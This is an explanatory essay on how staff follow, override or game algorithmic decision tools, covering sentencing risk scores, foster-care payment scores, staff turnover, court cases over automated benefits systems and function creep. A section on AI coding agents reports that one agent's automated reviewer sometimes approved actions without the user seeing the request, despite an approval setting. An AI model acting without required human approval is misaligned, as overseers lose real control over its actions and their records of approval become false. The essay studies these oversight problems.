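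Stevenson and Doleac measured the influence of this box by comparing people who scored just below the cut-off with people just above it. Defendants a point or two apart on the worksheet differ little, so a sudden jump in sentences at the cut-off probably comes from the recommendation. People just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The method would fail if officials had adjusted scores to push particular people under the line, but Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of this.

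They then compared defendants who were eligible for the assessment with those who were not, before and after 2002, to find the effect on the whole system. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change. Judges became more lenient towards people with a ticked box and harsher towards people without one. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases where they received one. They could disregard it without explanation. A Virginia judge who sentences outside the guideline range must justify this in writing, but the recommendation, a ticked box, only added diversion to the range, so the ordinary jail or prison sentence still counted as compliant. From 2009 the legislature also formally considered judges' compliance with the guidelines when deciding whether to reappoint them, but this gave them no incentive to follow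 the recommendation, because disregarding it did not make them less compliant.

The tool's influence faded over time. Stevenson and Doleac repeated their comparison on rolling two-year samples of cases and found the largest jump in sentence length in the first sample, which covered the financial years 2003 and 2004. The jump was smaller in the sample starting a year later, and in most later samples it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted also fell gradually, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% in the years up to 2017. The effects of novelty and training may have worn off, or judges may have tried the tool and found it uninformative. Only about 70% of defendants who appeared eligible for a score had one, partly because the data overstated who was eligible. The commission's staff also said that officials were less likely to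 complete the worksheet when the prosecutor had already agreed a sentence with the defence.

In Pennsylvania, judges hardly used their tool from the start. The state legislature ordered a sentencing risk assessment in 2010, and the state's sentencing commission launched one in July 2020. Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties. Two said they consulted it regularly, and neither could remember a case where it had changed what they did.

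Before the launch, the commission received more than 100 public testimonies, mostly hostile, and responded by removing the tool's score and a chart comparing the defendant with others. If the person was low or high risk, judges saw only the words "Additional Information", which was a suggestion to order a background report. But judges already had settled habits about these reports, and nearly half found them unhelpful, often because they could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. The pandemic disrupted the planned training. Several judges did not know where on the form the recommendation appeared, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they did not believe their county had such a tool.

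Pruss considers professional pride too simple an explanation for this, though one judge did say they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Four of the judges strongly supported risk assessment in general, but only one of them claimed to use this tool regularly. The interviews are limited evidence, because only 17% of the judges she approached took part and she discloses that she campaigns against such technology. But the commission's own figures are consistent with the interviews, since judges ordered background reports about as often after the launch as before.

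### Changing the facts to change the result

Unlike a judge who receives a recommendation, a caseworker whose software sets a payment cannot ignore the result, but can often change the information that goes into it. Saxena and Guha report on two years of research at a child welfare agency in Wisconsin, including 20 interviews and observation of 80 team meetings. Caseworkers there filled in the 104-item Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS). An algorithm used the answers to recommend mental health services and a level of foster care, and to calculate the state's payment to the foster parents, which rose with the child's recorded needs.

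Caseworkers raised the scores to increase the payments. They considered the basic rate too low, and they had too few good foster homes to risk losing one. Some foster parents also pressured them. One supervisor described parents who had received $1,500 for a previous child and now regarded that as their standard rate. The formula added to the problem. Caseworkers repeated the assessment every six months and the payment fell as a child got better, so a foster parent who took a child to therapy and helped them recover would earn less.

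An earlier study of the same child welfare system, *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), found the same practice. Most participants said that using CANS to set payments had caused several unintended consequences. One supervisor said that caseworkers were working out the rate that would keep foster parents happy, with little or no attention to the child's mental health.

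New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to raise a score without attracting attention. Most case managers at the agency left within two years, so this teaching could keep the practice going after those who started it had left. The files would show no overrides, although caseworkers had in effect chosen many of the payments.

### When departures help and when they do harm

The altered scores did some good. Frequent moves between foster homes tend to go with worse outcomes for children, and a higher payment could keep a child where they were. Caseworkers also corrected for what the assessment missed. It covered behaviour in the previous 30 days, but one child became so unwell around the holidays every year that a foster parent had to leave their job to provide full-time care, so staff raised the scores in advance. But the exaggerated scores also sent children to services they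 did not need and left the agency with unreliable records of children's mental health. When residential centres had no room, caseworkers changed scores to justify placing a child in a group or foster home not equipped to look after them. This made the shortage harder to see, because on paper the child's needs matched the placement.

In Virginia, judges' freedom to depart from the tool helped some defendants and harmed others. Youth adds many points to the risk score, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency. They were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert a defendant under 23 than an older one with the same score and recommended sentence. Young defendants' chance of incarceration, relative to that of older defendants, rose by 4 percentage points. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 if judges had fully complied with the tool. But among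 defendants with high scores, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black people than white people in the same position.

The people who lost most from the judges' discretion may have been the low-risk defendants who went to jail anyway. Every ticked box meant a recommendation for leniency, and judges disregarded more than half of these recommendations. The 2024 version of the study, which Stevenson and Doleac published under the same title, concludes that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but led to longer sentences for the young. Whether the judges were right therefore depends partly on how one weighs a young person's reduced culpability against an older person's low risk. That is a question of values, and making the score more accurate would not settle it.

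Kentucky introduced a risk tool for bail to get more people released before trial. Pruss summarises a study that found releases did not rise overall and racial disparities grew, because judges rejected recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Stevenson and Doleac's review of research on bail tools attributes the wider gaps largely to regional differences in how much judges used the tools. Such differences can widen the statewide gap even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike, for example if judges in mostly white areas follow lenient advice more often.

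Pruss describes another study, in which discretion narrowed a racial gap. Call screeners in Pennsylvania use an algorithm when deciding which reports of child neglect to investigate. They reduced its disparity between Black and white children by considering each family's situation as a whole and adjusting for errors they knew it made. Useful departures like these seem to need information about the case that the tool lacks, and some understanding of the tool's weaknesses. The freedom to depart from the tool's advice was clearly not enough on its own, since the Kentucky judges had it too.

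### What an override rate can and cannot show

An agency that wants to know whether its staff still make the decisions will probably look first at how often they override the tool. That figure is easy to collect but also easy to misread. In each of the invented offices below, staff handle 10,000 cases and override the tool 100 times.

| Office | Tool errors | Overrides | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs overturned | Wrong final decisions |
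|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

An override rate alone cannot show whether a tool is accurate or staff are deferring to it. All three offices have a rate of 1%, but office A has an accurate tool and excellent reviewers, reviewers in office B miss nine out of ten errors, and overrides in office C do more harm than good. If the rate in one of these offices fell to 0.5% next year, the tool might have improved or the staff might have stopped checking its output.

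Telling the offices apart requires rechecking cases in which staff accepted the tool's output. Suppose each office picks 200 of its 9,900 accepted cases at random and has experienced staff decide them afresh, without seeing the tool's output or the original decision, so that the tool does not sway them too. They would find no errors in office A and, on average, about 18 in office B. A sample with no errors is reassuring, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level, or some 150 wrong decisions among the accepted cases. The office also has to review the overrides, because office C's worst mistakes are there.

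*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long people take to review an AI system's proposals and how often they edit or reject them, and checking the quality of a sample of reviews. It also recommends giving reviewers some deliberately wrong proposals, which must be blocked from taking effect. In office B, reviewers who caught one error in ten would let about 45 of 50 such proposals through. The test works only if the planted errors resemble real ones, because almost any reviewer will catch an absurd proposal.

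Counting agreement can also exaggerate a tool's influence, because staff would sometimes have made the same decision without it. Virginia's judges followed 44% of the recommendations for diversion, but they also diverted 16% of the people who had no recommendation. For people near the cut-off, the recommendation changed the chance of incarceration by only 6 percentage points. Comparing people on either side of the cut-off is a better guide to the tool's influence than the 44%, and any agency that uses a cut-off and keeps the scores can attempt it. The comparison needs many cases close to the cut-off, and it is a poor guide to the tool's influence on people with very high or very low scores.

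All of these measures could miss the Wisconsin caseworkers, who overrode the tool through their answers on a questionnaire. To detect these overrides, an agency would have to compare the answers with independent evidence about the child, or look for scores that rose after someone complained about the payment. It can also be hard to decide what counts as an error. A wrong date of birth is easy to establish, but when a judge is lenient with a 20-year-old whom the score rates as high risk, the agency has to decide what the sentence was for before it can call the departure from the score a mistake.

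### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks, such as editing code or drafting emails. Many ask the user for permission before acting, so the user, like an official approving a tool's output, may be asked for approval dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined these approvals using data from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and grouped people by how long they had used it.

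New users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. This share rose to more than 40% by around 750 sessions of use, according to a summary of the study in jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% among people who had used it around ten times.

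Together, the two trends suggest that many users had stopped approving each step in advance and instead let the agent run, stepping in when something looked wrong. That may be a sensible use of attention, since a person who has just approved 40 harmless steps may not read the next one closely. But it depends on users noticing problems in time, and the research on pilots and plant operators suggests that people do this badly when problems are rare. The approval and interruption rates do not show how many mistakes users missed, and neither did the 1% override rate that all the invented offices shared.

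*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026; reposted by The Greek Courier) describes the rise as a gradual build-up of trust. It adds that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so part of the rise may be users adjusting the settings to their preferences once they know the product. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out the following February, so the most experienced users, who had reached 750 sessions, were averaging about five a day. Occasional users might behave quite differently.

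A setting that requires approval does not guarantee that a person gives it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude, even with the setting "Needs approval" switched on, an automated reviewer sometimes cleared an action without the user being told, such as creating an email draft. A draft is fairly harmless, and in ChatGPT the automated checks appeared to make the permissions stricter. But an organisation that used the setting as its record of human approval would wrongly believe that a person had approved that draft. Staff complacency would not be the cause, since the user never saw the request.

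### Which way the decision moves

Staff are most likely to defer to a tool when it is usually accurate and gives them a finished answer, and when they have little time and no separate information about the case. They are even more likely to defer if a target counts how often they disagree with it. People can more easily avoid a tool when their position is secure and they can disregard its output without explaining why, as the judges in Virginia and Pennsylvania could. They are also more inclined to avoid it when it serves a goal they don't share. Virginia's score was meant to predict reoffending, but the judges also considered how much blame a 20-year-old deserves.

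Staff may still work around a tool when its output is binding. In Wisconsin, making the output binding moved staff discretion from the result to the questionnaire, where it was harder to see. Monitoring can also backfire. Pruss cites research in which police officers and legal professionals resisted algorithms by delaying and by making the data useless, most strongly where managers could also use the algorithms to watch them. A strict target might therefore lead staff to comply in one office and enter false data in another, depending on who controls the inputs.

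Staff at the Wisconsin agency generally liked another tool, although they worked under the same pressures. Its scores tracked a child's recovery from trauma, and Saxena and Guha found that it worked because the agency had invested heavily in its use. Teams discussed each case in dedicated meetings, and one trained member did the scoring so that the others could concentrate on the child. Pay did not depend on the result. One agency's experience can't show which of these differences mattered most, but it suggests that the staff who objected to CANS did not object to scores in general.

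Little of this research follows the same people from their first use of a tool until it has become routine. Anthropic's data come closest because they cover accounts from sign-up onwards, but people who disliked the agent presumably stopped using it, which could raise average trust among those who remained. The Wisconsin research lasted two years and shows how a workaround spreads, but it did not measure how individual caseworkers changed. Pruss's interviews cover a single point in time, within about three years of the tool's launch. The Polish study reconstructs how the ministry designed its system, and the evidence about nH Predict so far consists of reported documents and contested claims.

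The Virginia study has the longest record, but it uses successive samples of cases from a court system whose judges changed over time. The early judges may have lost interest in the tool, or they may have kept using it until they retired, and their successors, who had missed the original training, may never have started. The state's data identify the judge in each case, so researchers could tell these explanations apart by tracking the judges who served throughout.

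## What an organisation loses when staff change

Turnover may have weakened the influence of Virginia's risk score, but it can also strengthen a tool's influence. An office whose staff know when to overrule its software may lose that ability over ten years simply because those people find other jobs.

Departing staff can take three things with them. One is *design knowledge*, or knowing why the designers built the system as they did. At Revenue NSW, anyone who helped choose the cut-offs would know whether holding back garnishee orders from a vulnerability score of 35%, rather than the model's own cut-off of 51%, was a deliberate safety margin. A newcomer who found the gap in the code might take it for a mistake and raise the 35% to 51%, so that people scoring between the two could have their bank accounts emptied.

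An organisation can also lose *unaided skill*, the ability to decide a case properly without the tool. Operators are more likely to have this skill than designers, but they can lose it while still in the job if they stop practising. An office can also forget that it once decided cases differently. A benefits manager may remember that nurses used to visit applicants at home, although she could never have done a nurse's assessment herself. Once nobody remembers the visits, staff are unlikely to ask whether to bring them back.

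### Naur's theory of a program

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that documents alone cannot preserve design knowledge. In his view, the main product of programming is the understanding programmers gain while writing and changing a program, and the program text is secondary. He called this understanding a *theory*, borrowing the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

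Programmers with the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of it deals with and why the piece is the way it is. They can also respond sensibly to a requested change, because they see how it resembles something the program already handles. Naur thought nobody could write this last ability down, because people recognise such resemblances as they recognise a face or a tune, without applying criteria. For example, someone who can recite Newton's laws still has to learn to see that they cover both a pendulum and a planet.

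His main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One team had written a good one, and a second team wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger programming language and a different computer. The second team got the full annotated program, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first team. Even so, in several major proposals it ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that the documentation discussed at length, and relied instead on patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. The first team spotted this instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first team's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

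Naur also described a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time for several years, starting when it was still being designed. They relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and could not imagine any further documentation that would help. The programmers who ran the system at individual sites had documentation and full guidance from the producer, yet they regularly had problems that the first group could easily solve.

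In Naur's terms, a program is alive while a team that has its theory controls it, and it dies when that team breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results. Its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A benefits agency could therefore make correct payments for years with a dead program. It would still have the formal power to change the rules, but its staff could not tell what a change would do, so they might leave the rules as departed colleagues had set them.

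Naur knew of these cases from his own experience or from people directly involved. The verdict on the compiler's later state rests on the findings of a member of the original team, who may have judged the successors' work too harshly. There is also no comparison with a team that stayed together, which might have cluttered the compiler in ten years too. Still, the example shows that capable and motivated people can have full documentation and miss the point of a design. It gives weaker support to Naur's claim that reviving a dead program from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible".

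He advised that a new team should normally discard a dead program and solve the problem from scratch, because building a theory to fit an existing text is slow and frustrating. If a new team did this with a decision tool, its understanding of the problem would probably differ from the old team's, so some claimants would get a different decision although the law had not changed.

### Programs that nobody understands

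Naur assumed that somebody had once understood the program, but Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned about systems for which this was no longer true. Rosenberg (1980) quotes his 1972 complaint in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised: "No human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says.'" Weizenbaum argued that if nobody can state the theory behind an output, nobody has a basis for challenging that output.

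The University of St Andrews lecture slide *What computers shouldn't do* reports the view that computers should not handle many kinds of decision, including law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning. It uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. A person may know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov. Similarly, a caseworker may know that a score comes from a model trained on old cases without knowing why a particular family scored high.

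Weizenbaum's worry about incomprehensible systems applies to turnover because, as Rosenberg points out, whether a system is comprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it and for what purpose. An airline reservation system can be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. A system can therefore become incomprehensible to an agency when the people who understood it leave, even if the code stays the same. Rosenberg also observes that people who depend on such a system must either do the computer's work themselves or accept its output uncritically. Staff who cannot do the work unaided have to accept the output.

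An agency can also buy a tool that none of its staff ever understood. Its officials may have as little control over the tool as those at an agency whose experts have left, but keeping the same staff would not have prevented this.

### How quickly the original staff disappear

If a fraction *q* of an office's staff leaves each year, and everyone is equally likely to go, then a fraction (1 − *q*)^*t* of the original staff remains after *t* years.

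| Yearly turnover | Left after 2 years | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 30% | 49% | 17% | 3% |

At 20% annual turnover, half of the original staff have left after just over three years. The group that designed a tool is often small, so how long its knowledge stays in the organisation depends partly on chance. If five people know why the rules are as they are, and each leaves independently at this rate, the chance that all five have left is about 14% after five years and 57% after ten.

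The same formula gives a rough upper limit on the share of staff who can decide cases without the tool. Five years after an office with 20% annual turnover automates, only about a third of its staff would have decided cases there without the tool, and they would be five years out of practice. The limit is higher if new recruits learned to decide such cases elsewhere.

Staff are rarely all equally likely to leave, so a formula that assumes they are can overestimate or underestimate retention. In a hypothetical office of 20 people, four understand the system's design. These four are in demand elsewhere and leave at a rate of 40% a year, while the other 16 leave at 15%. Turnover in the first year is exactly 20%. After five years the office should still have about 37% of its original staff, which is more than the formula predicts, but only 8% of the experts, or on average about a third of one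 person. A manager who looked only at overall retention would think the office was doing well and miss the loss of expertise.

Often, though, newcomers are the ones who leave. If the same two posts in an office of ten change hands every year, turnover is also 20%, but eight of the original ten staff are still there after five years. To learn how much knowledge is at risk, an agency would have to find out who holds it and how long they are likely to stay.

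### Turnover in child welfare

Most case managers at the Wisconsin child welfare agency left within two years, but Saxena and Guha give no exact turnover figures. If half of new case managers left within two years at a constant rate, yearly turnover would be about 29%, and 3% of them would remain after ten years. The real rate in the first two years must be higher, because more than half left. It probably falls later, because people who get through the first years of a hard job are more likely to stay.

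High turnover also means many staff are still learning the job at any given time. In a workforce of constant size, (1 − *q*)^*t* is also the share of current staff who have been there for at least *t* years. If a case manager needed two years to become fully competent (an illustrative figure), about half of a workforce with 29% turnover would still be learning. At the Wisconsin agency, each case manager handled about 20 cases.

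The agency's experience was concentrated among its supervisors. The eight whom Saxena and Guha interviewed had between 7 and 30 years of experience, although the researchers deliberately sought out experienced people, so their interviewees were not typical staff. Each supervisor managed six to eight case managers, oversaw about 140 cases and was responsible for the case managers' professional development. This arrangement suggests that the agency could lose more knowledge when one supervisor retires than when several case managers leave.

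Even staff who were there throughout can overlook a change in how their office makes decisions, perhaps because the form in front of them still looks familiar. Child welfare agencies had assessed families with structured questionnaires for decades before developers used those questionnaires to build algorithms. All the participants, including the veterans, recognised the questionnaires, but they did not actively recognise the automated parts, although these routinely frustrated them. The researchers found the problems only by asking about the frustrations.

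The interviewees could still judge the effects of CANS, the assessment whose scores caseworkers altered to raise payments. Four in five said it had harmed social work practice because it did not account for trauma. Someone who had only ever worked with CANS would presumably find this harder to see, but the study did not compare new and experienced staff. It found high turnover at an agency where software played a large part in decisions, but did not establish that the turnover weakened the staff's control.

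### Agencies that could not explain their own tools

The clearest examples of officials who did not understand their tools come from court cases. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) examines a series of lawsuits against American agencies. One concerns Arkansas, where nurses used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people got through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. A nurse interviewed each person, filled in a survey of 286 questions and could award up to 56 hours a week.

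In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services replaced the nurses' judgement with an algorithm that sorted people into categories. The department expected the software to be cheaper and to eliminate nurses' favouritism. The algorithm recorded that a person with an amputated foot had no foot problems. It assigned someone with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same care as someone with quadriplegia alone. People who sued the department had lost an average of 43% of their care hours.

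InterRAI, a non-profit coalition, licensed the algorithm behind the tool. Brant Fries had written the version in use in 2009, and a software vendor turned the algorithm into a working program. At the trial, the lawyer Kevin De Liban asked Fries to work through one woman's case by hand. Fries found that the system had made a mistake and said there were probably others. Nobody at the department had noticed the error, and officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. A federal judge barred the department from automating these decisions until it could explain the reasons behind them.

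The division of labour resembles that between the two teams in Naur's compiler story. The program's author could compare what it did with what it was supposed to do, while the people who had taken it over could not. However, De Liban's own work is a partial counterexample to Naur. He compared the code and the assessment handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had come to him for help, and worked out much of how the algorithm reached its results. An outsider can evidently learn a good deal about a program's behaviour from documents if he also has plenty of real cases and a strong reason to persist, but this doesn't tell him why the designers chose those rules.

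The department's officials had brought in an algorithm from outside, and nothing suggests that anyone on the staff had ever understood it. As far as the evidence shows, then, turnover did not cause the department's ignorance. The state did give up the nurses' part in the decision, but it did so as a matter of policy on a particular date.

Idaho comes closer to a real loss of design knowledge, because its health and welfare agency had built its own budget tool for home care. In Calo and Citron's account, lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) questioned employees under oath about how they had built it. Each said that someone else was responsible, until, as the ACLU's lawyer recalled, "everybody was pointing around in a circle". Calo and Citron don't say why. The people who knew may have left, each employee may have known only one part, or nobody may have wanted to take the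 blame in a lawsuit.

Michigan's unemployment agency employed 1,200 people, and officials expected a new automated system, MiDAS, to eliminate 400 of those jobs. After MiDAS went live in October 2013, about five times as many people were accused of fraud as under the old system. The agency made no effort to check the system's findings, and when it later reviewed them, it reversed 64%. Calo and Citron cite other estimates of the share of false accusations, ranging from 85% to more than 90%.

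A consultant found that MiDAS had trouble converting data from the old computer system. Staff who had used that system for years might have recognised the garbled records, and experienced fraud investigators might have questioned a fivefold increase. This is conjecture, because the agency had also decided that human review was unnecessary.

### Can an office go back?

An agency whose staff can still decide cases without the tool should be able to go back to doing so. Revenue NSW did this on a small scale when it returned to a manual process for ambulance bills and similar debts after two years of automated garnishee orders. Michigan completed its review of the fraud findings in August 2017, almost four years after the launch of its automated system, so it presumably still had, or could find, people able to judge whether a claimant had committed fraud.

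These returns to manual processing came fairly early. With 20% annual turnover, 64% of an office's earlier staff would still be there after two years and 41% after four. The examples don't show whether an agency could do the same after 15 years. They also include no measure of how well the staff decided, so they are better evidence that an agency can restart a manual process than that it kept its old standard.

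Whether an organisation can recover a lost skill also depends on where people learn it. Nursing schools will go on teaching nurses to assess patients whatever software Arkansas buys, so the state could hire nurses again. If only one tax office ever used a procedure, no one outside that office learns it, and when the last staff who know it leave, their successors would have to reconstruct it.

There is less evidence about whether an organisation forgets that it once worked differently. Calo and Citron quote the legal scholar Jeffrey Kahn, who thinks Americans born after the attacks of 11 September 2001 find the US no-fly lists for suspected terrorists as natural as airport searches. This is an observation about the public rather than a measurement, but the mechanism would be the same in an office that hires young people.

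The people affected by decisions can hold this memory too. The Arkansas claimants knew something had gone wrong partly because they used to get more hours. Someone who first applied a year later would have had no earlier award for comparison. Complaints might fall as the old claimants left the programme, even if the algorithm treated people as badly as before.

### Expertise and the right to decide

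Calo and Citron believe that the loss of expertise threatens the justification for agencies' power as well as the quality of their decisions. The US Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress, which delegates a great deal of power to agencies. The usual justification is that the world is too complicated for a few hundred legislators, while an agency can build up expertise, adapt to new circumstances and use discretion in individual cases. Courts defer to agencies' findings for much the same reason. If agencies hand their decisions to software that they don't understand and can't adjust, Calo and Citron argue, they give up the qualities that justified the delegation.

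Calo and Citron distinguish this from hiring contractors. A contractor may be hard to supervise, but is still a person who can know the subject, give reasons and respond when conditions change. They blame much of the problem on legislatures that have severely underfunded agencies. They recommend that agencies adopt technology only where it strengthens the reasons for trusting them with power, but they don't want to abolish agencies or ban automation.

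Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, whose article Calo and Citron criticise, are less worried. They thought machine learning could satisfy the constitutional rule that Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, because designers must always specify the system's goal and because an algorithm has no interests of its own to serve. Calo and Citron reply that this confuses the test for a lawful delegation with the reasons for allowing delegation at all.

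A broader defence holds that existing administrative law can accommodate automation if agencies use it responsibly. Officials already rely on instruments whose workings they can't explain. An inspector who fines a food company for storing meat too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works. On this view, an agency can justify a complex tool by stating its purpose, explaining the main design choices in general terms and showing that the tool does its job at least as well as the process it replaced. Software may even serve the legislature better than thousands of officials who each apply the law in their own way.

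The lawsuits give some support to both sides. They show, as Calo and Citron claim, that agencies have deployed tools they could not explain or correct. A Houston school district used a vendor's algorithm to rate teachers by their pupils' test results and got rid of some with low ratings, but never checked or audited the system. However, judges dealt with these cases under existing law. They found violations of due process in Idaho and Houston, and an Arkansas state court stopped the algorithm because the department had not disclosed during rulemaking that software would replace human decision-makers.

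The legal process was slow, though. In Arkansas, the claimants' lawyers told the court that exposing the error had taken them hundreds of hours and thousands of dollars. Calo and Citron also concede that lawsuits probably reveal the worst systems, and that most of their examples come from states, not the federal government. Their evidence therefore can't show how common the problem is. It also doesn't show that staff turnover caused the problem, since none of the cases depended on who had left.

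The defenders' position is vulnerable to staff turnover because it depends on agencies using tools responsibly. Somebody has to test the tool, audit it and notice when its purpose no longer fits the law. An agency can meet that condition in the year it adopts a tool and fail it ten years later with different staff, without anyone deciding to lower the standard. The comparison with a thermometer is misleading. Anyone can check one thermometer against another, but a tool that allocates home care contains many choices about what people need, and checking it requires someone who can judge that need independently.

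When an agency first introduces a tool, it can compare the results with the decisions its experienced staff are already making. After those staff leave, the remaining officials may have learned from the tool itself what a normal case looks like. If they then agree with 97% of its outputs, that rate may reflect their training as much as the tool's accuracy. Responsible automation, as its defenders define it, therefore depends partly on staff who can judge cases without the tool. The agency would have to replace the skill it loses when staff leave, through written records or regular practice on real cases. Even that may not be enough, since Idaho's agency knew that its budget tool needed recalculating and did not recalculate it.

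## What goes wrong when a tool is reused for another purpose

An agency can change who decides by putting an old tool to a new use, even if its staff and the code stay the same. The designers set the tool's thresholds with particular cases in mind. Once the agency runs other cases through the tool, those thresholds determine the outcome of cases of a kind the designers never considered, although the formal delegation has not changed.

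Critics usually call this function creep, which Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". A system's proper activity is roughly what it is supposed to do, which can be much less than what the software can do. The change is transformative if the system ends up doing a different kind of thing, and imperceptible if each step looks like a bit more of the same. Such a change is contestable because it needed discussion and people never got to discuss it. For Koops, this lack of acknowledgement is part of what separates function creep from innovation.

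A company might install a system to control who enters its grounds and later use it to track attendance. Kornweitz gives this example in *Change as a trace of dominant norms* and argues that such changes are routine. Developers build algorithmic systems so that people can repurpose them, and he calls this creep their "modus operandi". In his view, treating creep as an exception suggests that somebody controlled the system until something went wrong, and distracts from the question of who first defined its purpose.

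Kornweitz is right about the technology, but this is a weak objection to Koops's definition, which doesn't require creep to be rare or to be a technical fault. An agency that buys flexible software should expect its staff to find new uses for it, but the agency still has to decide what the software should do. If every new use counted as creep, we could no longer use the word to distinguish the changes that nobody discussed. Koops's definition therefore excludes reuse that people have openly debated, though such reuse can still go badly wrong.

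### Four kinds of reuse

An agency can reuse a tool for a new decision, on a new population, or in a new place, or it can attach a stronger consequence to the same output. Many cases combine several of these changes.

When staff use a tool for a new decision, its output still measures what the designers chose, but staff read it as a measure of something else. Kornweitz describes research by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues on a system that gave patients health risk scores based on the cost of their care. Cost may be sensible to predict when planning a budget, but it is a poor measure of need because the health system spent less on Black patients. The software therefore rated them healthier than equally sick white patients. Revenue NSW also applied its garnishee system to a new decision when it extended the system from fines to ambulance bills, under an Act that gave officials more discretion.

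A new population may contain far fewer of the people the tool is meant to find, or those people may show different signs. A new place may have different laws, record-keeping and staff. Attaching a stronger consequence to the tool's results is the easiest change to miss, because the software and the people it scores can both stay the same. For example, an office that used to send a letter to people the tool flagged may stop their payments instead.

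### The portability trap

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *portability trap* for the general mistake of failing to see that a solution designed for one social context may mislead or do harm when reused in another. Programmers are especially prone to this because they are trained to see reusable code as more useful and elegant than code tied to one setting. Machine learning encourages the habit by grouping problems by type of task. Predicting whether someone will reoffend, default on a loan or be a bad employee counts as "classification" in each case, so the same method seems to fit all three.

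Which mistakes matter most depends on the setting. An employer screening CVs may not mind letting some weak candidates through, because the interview will catch them, but a rejected candidate gets no further chance. Selbst and colleagues suggest that in criminal justice the worse error may be a false alarm, which keeps someone locked up. A definition of fairness that suits one setting can be wrong for the other. Local concerns may differ enough even between two courts that a tool doesn't transfer well.

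Whether a tool is fair in a new setting also depends on how staff there use it. A vendor might promise that a court using certain thresholds will keep racial disparities below a given level. That promise depends on judges following the tool, and it may not hold if they follow it only some of the time or depart from it more often for one group. Kentucky's judges and Pennsylvania's child welfare screeners departed from their tools in very different ways, so a fairness test in one office is weak evidence of fairness in the other.

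Engineers have techniques for adapting a model to new data, but Selbst and colleagues object that these treat context as only a statistical shift in people's characteristics and outcomes. They also argue that the more carefully a designer fits a tool to one court, the harder it is to use elsewhere. An agency that borrows a well-designed tool may therefore have more to redo than one that borrows a crude tool.

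### The same tool with fewer true cases

An example with invented figures illustrates the effect of a new population. A benefits office has a tool that detects 80% of people who are wrongly receiving payments and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. The office first uses it on people whose claims staff already find suspicious, 20% of whom are wrongly receiving payments. Later it uses the same tool on ordinary claimants, for whom the figure is 2%. The counts for 10,000 people in each group are as follows.

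| | Suspicious claims | Ordinary claimants |
|---|---:|---:|
| True cases | 2,000 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 1,600 | 160 |
| True cases missed | 400 | 40 |
| Other people wrongly flagged | 800 | 980 |
| All flags | 2,400 | 1,140 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 14% |

If *p* is the share of true cases, *d* the detection rate and *w* the share of innocent people wrongly flagged, the share of flags that are right is *dp* / (*dp* + *w*(1 − *p*)). Only *p* has changed here, and there are now so many innocent people that the 10% wrongly flagged far outnumber the guilty people the tool finds.

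A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the problem and think the tool had improved, because it classifies 88% of the suspicious claims correctly and 89.8% of the ordinary ones. To make two-thirds of its flags right again, the office would have to cut the false positive rate from 10% to about 0.8%. Operators are also likely to keep trusting the flags, having learned from the suspicious claims that the tool is usually right. If they accept its flags on ordinary claims without checking, they will be wrong six times out of seven.

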